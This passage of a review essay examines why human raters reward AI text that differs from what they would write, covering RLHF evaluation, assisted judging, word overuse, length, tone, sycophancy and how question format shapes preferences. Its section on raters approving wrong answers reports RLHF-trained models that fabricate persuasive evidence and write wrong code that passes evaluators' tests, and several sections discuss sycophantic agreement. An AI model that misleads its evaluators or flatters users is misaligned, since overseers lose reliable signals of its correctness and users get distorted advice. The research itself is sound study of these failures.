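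One reply is that a judge doesn't have to settle every case. A judge who can't tell whether a program will stop can reject it and ask for one that obviously does. An annotator can likewise prefer the answer whose claims are easy to check. This works only if judges know when they cannot tell, and a mistaken answer can look clear. In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that he and Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, mainly disagree about how easy checking generally is, which matters because easy checking would make it safe to delegate much work to AI. But even if checking an answer is easier than writing one, it may still be too hard to do well in the few minutes an annotator has.

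### When raters approve wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how well people judged a model's work before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program, and paid them more for correct judgments.

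| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Evaluators put in no less effort after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs. On questions with the task-specific reward model, they were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance and consistent with a negative ρ.

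Leike and colleagues had expected explanations to help with questions of this kind, but here the model's arguments misled people. After RLHF, the model fabricated more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its incorrect programs became harder to read and often passed every test that evaluators thought to write. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem probably came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

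The size of the effect is in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task never received the passage. The model in training received only the opening, which in 86 to 88 per cent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. This left it little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. They repeated the training for the general reward model with the full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent.

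Restoring the missing text explained only part of the difference. When the critics kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows how often people would approve the corrected model's remaining mistakes. The cuts were less severe in the programming task, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if they explained most of the effect there. Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a response from the original team, who say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate real annotators who have no time to check long sources.

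If that response is right, the experiment is best read as a test of what happens when judges cannot check the work. It shows how judging above one's own level can fail, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related pattern in a different setting. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48 per cent increase, and in a simulated marketplace the model also made more unverified claims and more statements that were true but misleading. These results alone do not prove that the misleading language caused the higher ratings.

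### Giving judges help

Leike and colleagues expected some work to be too complex for people to evaluate alone. They proposed training assistants with human feedback, then using those assistants to help people evaluate the next, more capable system. Recent experiments with simpler kinds of help have had mixed results.

For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1 per cent of the time, a majority vote of raters 80.6 per cent, and an AI fact-checker 87.7 per cent. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, however, the majority vote was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. When the raters were also given search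 results and quoted evidence, overall accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent, which implies that they got about 85 per cent of the 280 sentences right.

When raters saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence as well as the plain evidence, they relied on the AI too much. As raters became more practised, even the evidence alone stopped helping, and by then the more leading kinds of help did harm.

In a larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including deceptive model behaviour, unsafe actions by AI agents and factual questions. Groups of three unaided raters were right 62.5 per cent of the time. Their accuracy was 61.7 per cent when they saw three candidate answers from a model, each with a short rationale. It was 64.5 per cent with a second method, which split each task into parts and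 filled in those the model was confident about.

These averages hide a large change in which items people got right. On questions the model had answered wrongly, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent with the candidate answers, and from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent with the divided tasks. Accuracy rose on questions the model had answered correctly. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish what effect the help itself had. The pattern is still worrying for anyone who relies on assisted judges, because a human check is most valuable where the model is wrong. People had many corrections to offer, since the unaided groups were right and the model was wrong on about 13 per cent of all 3,957 items.

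Debate, in which two sides argue for different answers before a judge, may reduce this deference. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, while the accuracy of judges who heard a single adviser argue for one answer fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. However, the debate judges started lower, which left them more room to improve, and a smaller gain on related topics was not statistically significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies the harder case that matters for training, in which a weaker judge labels a stronger model's answers. It also cites earlier work in which debate did better than other methods, though every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

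### What happens when experts write

If the gap comes from a lack of skill, it should shrink when better writers produce the human texts. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a model whose texts score 1 point higher than the human texts wins 73 per cent of comparisons. The rate falls to 50 per cent if the human texts improve by 1 point, and to 27 per cent if they improve by 2. If people can also judge work better than their own, the rate should fall in this way whoever does the judging.

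*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) provides the best test so far. The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. In a further test, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

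The results are odds ratios, which here divide the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human one. If p is the share choosing the AI text, the ratio is (p / (1 − p))², which makes a preference look stronger than the share does. The table converts the ratios for writing quality back into approximate shares.

| Judges | Chose the prompted models' text | Chose the fine-tuned model's text |
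|---|---|---|
| Expert writers | 27% (odds ratio 0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| General readers | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |

The expert writers' choices fit the skill account well. These skilled writers preferred each other's work to that of the prompted models by nearly three to one, so as a group they produced what they rewarded. After fine-tuning improved the model, they preferred its text, as the account also predicts. Part of the improvement came from removing clichés and other habits typical of AI prose. A detector identified 97 per cent of the prompted passages as AI-written, but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. The task favoured the fine-tuned model, because training on an author's complete works prepares a model very well to imitate that author. When judging stylistic fidelity alone, experts chose its text about 74 per cent of the time.

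The general readers are a problem for the skill account because they chose the prompted models' text more often than not over the work of some of the best young writers available. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes a similar pattern across earlier studies, in which ordinary readers favoured AI texts over those of average writers and even over canonical authors such as Shakespeare. Defending the account by saying that general readers failed to notice how good the experts' writing was would mean giving up the claim that people can judge work above their own level. The account needs that claim if comparisons are to keep improving a model.

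Agreement among the judges gives some support to this answer. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured it with κ, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. On the quality of the prompted passages, κ was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. Two general readers would therefore agree on about 55 per cent of pairs, compared with 51 per cent by chance, so their individual choices contained little information about any shared standard of quality.

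General readers may also have wanted different things from the writing than experts did. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed the reasons that the same 28 experts and 131 lay judges gave for their choices. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow. Experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, and how imagery and syntax served the meaning. Someone who reads for ease can still judge it accurately. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected general readers to agree less because their tastes vary.

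When Chakrabarty and Dhillon told expert writers that they had preferred AI passages, many said in interviews that they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Some began to judge writing less by its aesthetic quality and more by the process and intention behind it. Readers cannot express that preference in a blind comparison of two passages.

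## Features of a text that raters reward and writers seldom use

The lay judges chose AI passages for two features of the text, flow and clarity. A feature contributes to the gap only if people reward it more than they use it, so researchers need to measure both how often raters choose the text with the feature and how often people use it when they write for the same prompts. Suppose that raters choose the answer with a bulleted list 69 per cent of the time. If 69 per cent of them would have written a list, they may all be choosing the kind of answer they would have written, but if only 20 per cent would have, many are rewarding something they don't produce.

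Many studies of raters' tastes measure only what raters reward, not what they write, because both answers in a typical comparison come from a model. The results can wrongly suggest that raters prefer longer answers than they would write themselves. For example, a rater who would write 80 words may well prefer a 60-word answer to a 30-word one.

### Vocabulary

The most direct attempt at both measurements concerns words that language models overuse, such as "delve" and "intricate". To find out whether annotators' tastes could be part of the cause, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, first looked for words that Meta's Llama 3.2 model uses more after training on human preferences. They took 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available, and had two versions of the model continue each abstract from its first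 half. The Base version had learned only to predict text, while Meta had trained the Instruct version further on instructions and preferences. Each version wrote over two million words.

Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did. It also used 813 of them more often than the scientists had in their own second halves, which served as the human baseline. For example, forms of the verb "underscore" appeared 125 times per million words in Instruct's text and 4 times in Base's.

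Juzek and Ward then built pairs of abstracts that differed mainly in these words. They reduced 50 abstracts to keywords and had Instruct write 500 new abstracts from each set. After discarding any outside 90 to 110 words, and any containing one of 21 notorious words such as "realm", they had 8,710. They gave each word w a score based on its frequency f in the two versions' text:

score(w) = (1/1000) × 100 × (f_Instruct(w) − f_Base(w)) / f_Base(w)

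An abstract's score is the sum of its words' scores, and each use of "underscore" adds about 2.8 points. The researchers took the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring abstracts for each set of keywords and kept the 30 pairs with the largest score differences. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 points and 105 words, and the low-scoring ones averaged 1.7 points and 104 words.

The researchers recruited 400 participants from countries in Africa, Asia and elsewhere in the Global South, where AI companies often hire annotators. Each participant was to judge 20 pairs of texts, placed left and right at random. The researchers excluded 158 participants for failing attention checks, 11 for completing too little and 18 for repeatedly answering too fast. This left 4,039 of a possible 8,000 ratings, of which 52.4 per cent favoured the version with more of the overused words.

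A preference rate of 52.4 per cent corresponds to a reward lead of only 0.1 in the Bradley–Terry formula. Juzek and Ward had expected a subtle preference, which training could enlarge. The preference was statistically significant in their main test, but that test treats all the ratings as independent, although each participant supplied up to 20 and each pair received about 135. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but the significance test they report for it compares the average with zero instead of 50 per cent. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts the plausible range at roughly 49 to 56 per cent. The experiment therefore does not rule out that raters had no preference.

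The word "nuanced" complicates the result further. It had the largest relative increase from Base to Instruct, and a single use adds 8.3 points, more than the average high-scoring abstract's total. In pairs where the high-scoring version contained it, only 46.6 per cent of ratings favoured that version, compared with 54.5 per cent in the other pairs. The researchers noticed this only afterwards and suggest that the word may have stuck out to participants. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with participants from India. It found no significant preference overall in 607 ratings, but participants disliked abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence. People may have liked these words until they came to associate them with AI.

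The exclusions are harder to interpret. Removing people who click at random makes any real preference easier to see, but Juzek and Ward also suggest that hurried annotators may use certain words as a shortcut for judging quality. A study that keeps only careful readers would tend to miss this.

Even a firm preference would have shown only a gap between two groups. Scientists wrote the baseline abstracts and online participants rated the texts. Nobody asked the participants to write any abstracts, so they might use "underscore" freely themselves. The earlier study offers some evidence against a regional explanation, since Juzek and Ward did not find the overused words especially common in any of the several national varieties of English they sampled.

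### Length and lists

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides an early measurement of raters' taste for length. Its 16 crowdworkers compared answers written by a small model, and preferred the longer answer 62 per cent of the time and an answer with a list 69 per cent of the time. These rates correspond to reward leads of about 0.5 and 0.8, much larger than the effect of vocabulary.

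The same preference for length can distort comparisons between models. Dubois and colleagues asked ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and its answers averaged 333. Crowdworkers preferred ChatGPT's answers to a reference model's 53 per cent of the time, and preferred those of a much smaller model, trained with RLHF, to the same reference model's 55 per cent of the time. The smaller model's answers averaged roughly 500 to 680 characters, depending on how long it had trained. The researchers thought the length limit probably explained this surprising result.

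The study did not compare these preferences with human-written answers, and a rough comparison with InstructGPT's demonstrations is inconclusive. Assuming four characters per token, the demonstrations averaged about 150 characters for annotators' simple prompts and 350 for customers' realistic ones. The small model in AlpacaFarm averaged 278 characters before RLHF. Raters who prefer longer answers than that could be rewarding text less like what people write for simple prompts, but more like what they write for realistic ones.

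The Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues studied provide a better baseline, because people and models summarised the same posts. The RLHF models wrote longer summaries than people did. But the researchers had kept only posts whose human-written summaries fell within a narrow range of lengths, which partly determined how short the human summaries were.

Raters' preference for length also has a limit. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), quality ratings rose with length until answers became repetitive. Neither study counted how often people use lists when writing answers, so the 69 per cent figure has no human baseline.

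### Confident and hesitant answers

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone makes mistakes harder to notice. They gave five models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, assertively, or in simpler or more complex language, and compared the results with answers written without them. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated each answer's quality, marked its errors, and rated its assertiveness and complexity. The researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

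| Hidden instruction | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which contained the most. They marked errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones, even though they were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Cautious answers contained fewer errors partly because they tended to be shorter. The researchers were also not fully impartial, since they were testing their own hypothesis.

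Assertiveness also correlated strongly with overall quality ratings (0.68). This could mean that raters reward assertiveness, or that they perceive good answers as more assertive.

Hosking and colleagues' experiment has no human baseline for tone, because it included no human-written texts with varying assertiveness. An earlier part of the study included human-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Raters who judged only overall quality gave them 3.62 out of 5, the third-highest score among five sources, with the four models ranging from 3.49 to 3.79. Nobody rated how assertive the human texts were, and professional writers of product descriptions presumably write assertively. The experiment is good evidence that tone misleads raters, but it doesn't show that raters want more confidence than writers express.

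Annotators may also dislike expressions of uncertainty without favouring expressions of certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets for both kinds, such as "I'm not sure, maybe" and "I'm 100% certain". Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.47 per cent of chosen texts and 5.02 per cent of rejected ones. The researchers had expected annotators to favour certainty, but expressions of certainty were also slightly rarer in chosen texts (2.72 per cent, against 2.95 per cent of rejected ones). Annotators chose texts with expressions of uncertainty about 9 per cent less often than plain ones. The datasets' names suggest that at least one contains synthetic data, so the figures may not reflect human judgment alone.

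The nearest substitute for a baseline of how often people hedge is the behaviour of base models, which have learned only to predict text, most of it presumably written by people. Zhou and colleagues found that base models answering multiple-choice questions used uncertain expressions more often than certain ones, while models trained with RLHF did the reverse. This fits the idea that people hedge more in their own writing than they like others to, but a base model answering multiple-choice questions is a poor guide to how an annotator would write.

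Annotators may also have had good reason to reject hesitant answers. In the same study, models were right 32 per cent of the time when they expressed uncertainty and 53 per cent when they expressed certainty. An annotator who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject hesitant answers more often. The datasets contain no pairs that differ only in whether the answer hedges.

### Agreement with the user

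Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a cause in 15,000 comparisons from a dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature mattered:

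P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight annotators seem to give the feature. A single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the features most predictive of preference, but annotators also favoured truthfulness.

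In a second test, the user stated one of 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that convincingly agreed with it. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. These crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions, so the test measured whether the agreeing answer could persuade bystanders. It is weak evidence of how much people enjoy having their own beliefs confirmed.

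The researchers also wrote short corrections without explanations. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic answer to these corrections 95 per cent of the time. The comparison was uneven, because the sycophantic answers were elaborate and the researchers had selected each as the best of 4,096 attempts. When the truthful answer included an explanation, the reward model usually preferred it, but it still chose the sycophantic answer 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

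Later work suggests that raters' preference for agreement is modest and often reasonable. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score replies on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They scored replies from HH-RLHF, the source Sharma and colleagues used; Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models; and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The last column below shows how often people chose the more agreeable reply when the two replies' scores differed.

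| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Share for the more agreeable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Some of this agreement was deserved. When the user had made a valid factual claim, more agreeable replies won about 14 percentage points more often than they lost in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, 3 in HH-RLHF and −2 in Community Alignment. Voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site, thus seem to reward undeserved agreement, while annotators in Community Alignment, a study of diverse values, do not. These differences may depend more on who the raters are and what role they have than on any general human liking for flattery.

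*ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. Preferred replies offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem or to avoid recommending action. Annotators seem to have rewarded a gentle manner more than agreement in substance.

The same study also compared models' replies to people seeking advice with replies written by other people, and found the human replies much less validating. Annotators prefer emotional validation, so it is one of the better candidates for a feature that raters reward and writers seldom use. But the writers and the annotators were different groups. Someone who answers a stranger online may feel free to be blunt, while an annotator asked to write an assistant's reply might be as gentle as the models are.

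Nobody has shown how validating such an annotator would be, and results from the training stages of recent open models do not answer the question. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran the ELEPHANT tests on three model families after each stage. Scores rose from 41–53 per cent in the base models to 75–84 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then changed them by no more than four points. If people had written the demonstrations, this would suggest that they write responses about as agreeable as the ones they reward. But in Tülu 3, one of the three families, the human-written No Robots dataset supplies only about 1 per cent of the examples, and the demonstrations mostly show how other models write.

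### Familiar phrasing

Annotators may also favour text that sounds familiar, perhaps because it is easier to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Verbalized Sampling*, and model the reward that annotators' choices imply as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

Here r_true is the answer's actual merit, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that a base model would produce it, a measure of familiarity. An answer 20 times as probable as another of equal merit scores about 3α higher. The estimated α was positive in pairs of answers that annotators had rated equally correct.

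A positive α shows a gap only if people write less familiar text than they reward, and one small piece of evidence suggests they don't. Juzek and Ward (2024) measured how surprising 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them were to two versions of Llama 2. The human abstracts were very slightly less surprising to the base version (1.616 against 1.633, where lower means less surprising), so by that measure they were about as familiar as ChatGPT's text. ChatGPT's text was clearly less surprising only to the version tuned for chat (0.886 against 1.051). Some of the human abstracts may have been in Llama 2's training data, which would make them look more familiar than they are.

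A preference for familiar text would also be hard to reconcile with a preference for overused words, since scientists seldom used those words before 2020. Raters could have both preferences if they like conventional sentences with an occasional impressive word, but nobody has tested this.

### When the feature is real quality

Many of these features could simply accompany better answers. Longer answers often contain more information, lists can make steps easier to follow, and knowledgeable people tend to sound confident. If the longer answer in each pair were better by half a point on the Bradley–Terry scale, raters who gave length no weight at all would still choose it 62 per cent of the time, exactly the figure in AlpacaFarm. The equation that Stiennon and colleagues used for length can be adapted to any feature:

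log-odds of preferring A to B = (q_A − q_B) + b(f_A − f_B)

Here q is an answer's quality apart from the feature, f is how much of the feature it has, and b is how much raters reward the feature itself. If q and f rise together, raters' choices alone are not enough to distinguish a large b from a large difference in quality.

Matched pairs address this by making q_A and q_B as similar as possible. Juzek and Ward came closest, because their abstracts had the same keywords, author and length. But they acknowledge that the high-scoring abstracts might also have differed in sentence structure. The quality of the science written around the keywords could have differed between versions too. Hosking and colleagues' hidden instructions changed the content of answers as well as their tone, so the researchers had to check the facts separately.

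Statistical controls, such as Stiennon and colleagues' adjustment for length or Sharma and colleagues' control for 22 other features, subtract the influence of the features the researchers measured. They can remove too little, because quality has aspects that nobody measured. A control for length can also remove too much. If a summary is longer because it includes a key event that the shorter one omits, the adjustment treats readers' justified preference for that information as a preference for length.

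Another weakness of controls that rely on raters' own judgments of quality is that raters can miss errors. *Verbalized Sampling* compared answers that annotators had rated equally correct, but Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers overlooked most of the errors in assertive answers. Two answers with the same rating can therefore differ in correctness. If familiar phrasing makes mistakes harder or easier to notice, the estimate of α includes the effect of that difference.

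Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring how a feature affects readers. Zhou and colleagues had 25 people play a trivia game in which an AI agent sounded certain when it was right and unsure when it was wrong. Players could accept the answer or look it up, and they made the correct decision 97 per cent of the time on questions chosen to be too hard for most of them. Honest expressions of uncertainty helped these readers, even though annotators choose texts that contain them slightly less often. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed a personal conflict with either a sycophantic model or a less agreeable one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated its responses higher and trusted it more, but were less willing to repair the conflict.

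An outcome measure needs an agreed goal, such as the right answer to a trivia question. A wedding speech or a comforting message has no such goal apart from how its audience responds, and a warm tone or an easy rhythm may be part of what makes it good. If so, a matched pair of texts can't vary the tone or rhythm while holding quality constant. There is still a gap if people seldom write this way themselves, but it is no longer evidence that their judgments are biased.

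## Acting, choosing and stating a principle

In studies of writing, skill and quality are hard to rule out as explanations for the gap. But driving a little more cautiously takes no special talent, so if people want to be driven differently from how they drive, the gap must have at least one other source.

### Drivers as passengers

For *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), Basu, Yang and colleagues put 15 students in a driving simulator. In the first session, each student drove a 9.6-mile track with 14 tasks, such as changing lanes when the car ahead slowed down. In a later session, they rode as passengers through some of the same situations in four simulated autonomous cars. One car replayed the student's own driving, another replayed a different participant's, a third drove aggressively, and the fourth drove defensively. The researchers changed the scenery, smoothed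 the steering, and did not tell the students that their own driving was among the four.

The students rated each ride for comfort, safety, everyday preference and similarity to their own driving. The researchers scored how defensive each style was, using measures such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed through a turn. On average, students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four test tasks.

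The difference was significant on only two of the tasks. On another task, which involved a forced lane change, several students had driven more defensively than the defensive car, and the average preferred style was more aggressive than the students' own. One student, riding with a replay of their own driving, said, "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

On each task, between 7 and 10 of the 15 students misidentified their own driving style, yet between 12 and 14 preferred whichever style they thought was closest to their own. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. But students gave both ratings in the same interview, so those who enjoyed a ride may also have assumed that it resembled their own driving.

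The study is small, and its main statistical test treats about 60 choices as independent although only 15 people made them. With only four styles on offer, a student who wanted slightly more caution might have had to accept a lot more. Skill also played some part, because the simulator's brakes and steering felt unfamiliar and the least experienced drivers could not use it properly. But any competent driver can leave a longer gap, so a better explanation is that people experience a drive differently as passengers. Basu and colleagues cite earlier work by Horswill and McKenna, who found that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control.

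Annotators also know what they meant when they write, but have only the text when they judge someone else's work, so they might want more explanation from others than they would think to supply. This is an analogy that the driving experiment does not test. Writers can also misjudge their own habits, as Baumler and colleagues' participants did when they accepted drafts in the model's style as representative of their own.

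### What an act can reveal

Economists have a precise account of how to infer a preference from an act. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that if a shopper buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, they reveal a preference for the first. A consistent shopper will then buy the second bundle only when the first is too expensive. If the shopper bought bundle x₁ at prices p₁ and bundle x₂ at prices p₂, the condition is

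if p₁·x₁ ≥ p₁·x₂, then p₂·x₁ > p₂·x₂

where p·x is the cost of bundle x at prices p.

Comparisons fit this scheme well, because the researcher knows both options and the annotator could have chosen either. Demonstrations fit it less well, because the options depend on the writer's time, knowledge and skill, and nobody else knows which texts the writer could have produced. A demonstration shows only that the writer preferred it to the other texts they could have written. An annotator who writes an 80-word answer and later prefers a model's 150-word answer has therefore not violated Samuelson's condition if they could not have written the longer one at the time.

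Basu and colleagues' students could have driven more defensively, so they do not seem to have the same defence, but their behaviour is inconsistent only if driving defensively and being driven defensively are the same good. Someone may reasonably enjoy taking a corner fast and dislike being a passenger when somebody else does it. Likewise, an annotator may like writing bluntly and dislike reading blunt answers. Samuelson's condition can show whether such a person is inconsistent only after somebody decides which options count as the same, and the data alone do not settle that.

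Acts also differ in whether they have consequences for the person acting. In a 2001 review of experiments on how much people would pay for goods, John List and Craig Gallet concluded that people overstate their valuations by a factor of about three, on average, when the payment is hypothetical. Most annotation is hypothetical in a similar sense, because annotators seldom have to rely on the answer they prefer. Their rankings would stay the same if they overvalued every answer by the same factor, but could change if they overvalued some qualities more than others, for example by giving a careful list of warnings more credit than they would if they had to read it every day. This too is an analogy, and testing it would require annotators to rely on the answers they chose.

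### How the question changes the answer

Psychologists have found many cases in which equivalent ways of asking about people's preferences give different answers. This should not happen if people consult a fixed set of preferences. Tversky considered it perhaps the main reason to think that people instead construct their preferences as they answer.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported an early example in 1971. People often chose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. One explanation is the compatibility hypothesis, which Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990) discuss in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*. A feature counts for more when it resembles the form of the response, so the size of a cash prize matters more when people have to answer with a sum of money. By analogy, an annotator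 who scores an answer out of 100 might give more weight to things they can count, such as errors, than one who only picks a favourite.

A second effect is that when people choose between two options, the more important feature tends to decide the choice. Matching, in which people fill in a missing value to make the options equally attractive, makes them trade one feature against another. One problem in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) involved two road-safety programmes, of which the more expensive would prevent more casualties. Most people chose the more expensive one. When others had to say what it should cost to be as attractive as the cheaper one, they usually named a figure below its actual cost, which implies that they preferred the cheaper programme.

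This could affect annotation. In an invented example, answer A makes nine correct points in 300 words and answer B makes eight in 100 words. An annotator who cares most about correctness picks A. But when asked how short A would have to be to equal B, the same annotator says 150 words, which implies that B is better than the 300-word A. Writing resembles this matching task because a writer constantly weighs making another point against adding length. Annotators could therefore write answers like B and reward answers like A without any change in what they value.

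Ratings may give a third result. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extended the earlier work and found that the most important feature counted most in choices, least in matching, and in between on rating scales. Recent work by Dsouza and Kovatchev, cited in a footnote in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), found ratings and comparisons about equally reliable for annotation, but two equally reliable methods can still weight features differently.

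Seeing options together can also change how people value them. Christopher Hsee (1996) asked people to value second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries and in perfect condition, and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary valued the intact one more highly, while those who saw both valued the larger one more highly. Anyone can see that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they have another number to compare it with.

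Writers normally work on one text, while judges in a comparison see at least two. Suppose that an answer's apparent value is

polish + k × completeness

where k is 0.2 for an answer seen alone and 1 for answers seen side by side. Answer A has a polish of 2 and a completeness of 1, and answer B has a polish of 1 and a completeness of 3.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone (k = 0.2) | 2.2 | 1.6 |
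| Seen side by side (k = 1) | 3.0 | 4.0 |

A writer who has produced A would see little reason to add to it, because they can't see what is missing. If the same person later compares A with B, B's score is 1 higher, which gives it a 73 per cent chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry formula. This would create a gap between what the writer produces and what they reward in any feature that is hard to assess alone, such as completeness, even though their values stayed the same. The numbers are invented, though, and writers do sometimes compare drafts. Researchers could test this idea by asking the same annotators to rate answers one at a time and then in pairs, and checking whether completeness counts for more in the pairs.

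How annotators rank two answers can also depend on the other answers shown. Simonson and Tversky proposed that an option becomes more attractive when it is in the middle of a set and less attractive when it is the most extreme. Annotators who rank answers of 80, 150 and 300 words might therefore put 150 ahead of 300, while annotators who rank 150, 300 and 600 words put 300 ahead of 150. A standard reward model could not fit both rankings, because the Bradley–Terry formula compares two answers without considering the others. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time, so this effect may have influenced their rankings.

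Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, came closest to testing whether the method of asking matters for AI outputs. They re-recruited 530 people from PRISM, a 2023 dataset of conversations with language models. In each trial, a participant talked to four unidentified models side by side, then ranked them, scored them from 0 to 100, and said how much they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription to each. On average, all three methods produced the same ordering of the models, but individuals often gave inconsistent answers. The highest-scored model was also ranked first in only 68.8 per cent of trials, although the participant gave both answers about the same conversations in the same sitting.

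The participants' behaviour agreed even less with their judgments. Kirk and colleagues recorded which model each person wrote to first and how much they wrote to each. The favourite according to these measures matched the favourite in the explicit judgments only about 30 to 39 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent by chance. However, the amount people write is an ambiguous sign of preference, because they may write more when they enjoy the conversation or when the model keeps misunderstanding them.

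These results suggest that changing how people are asked to judge AI outputs makes their judgments much less consistent but does not change which model wins on average. They do not show whether people weigh features such as correctness and length differently depending on the method, and they do not cover writing.

### What people say they value and what they rate highly

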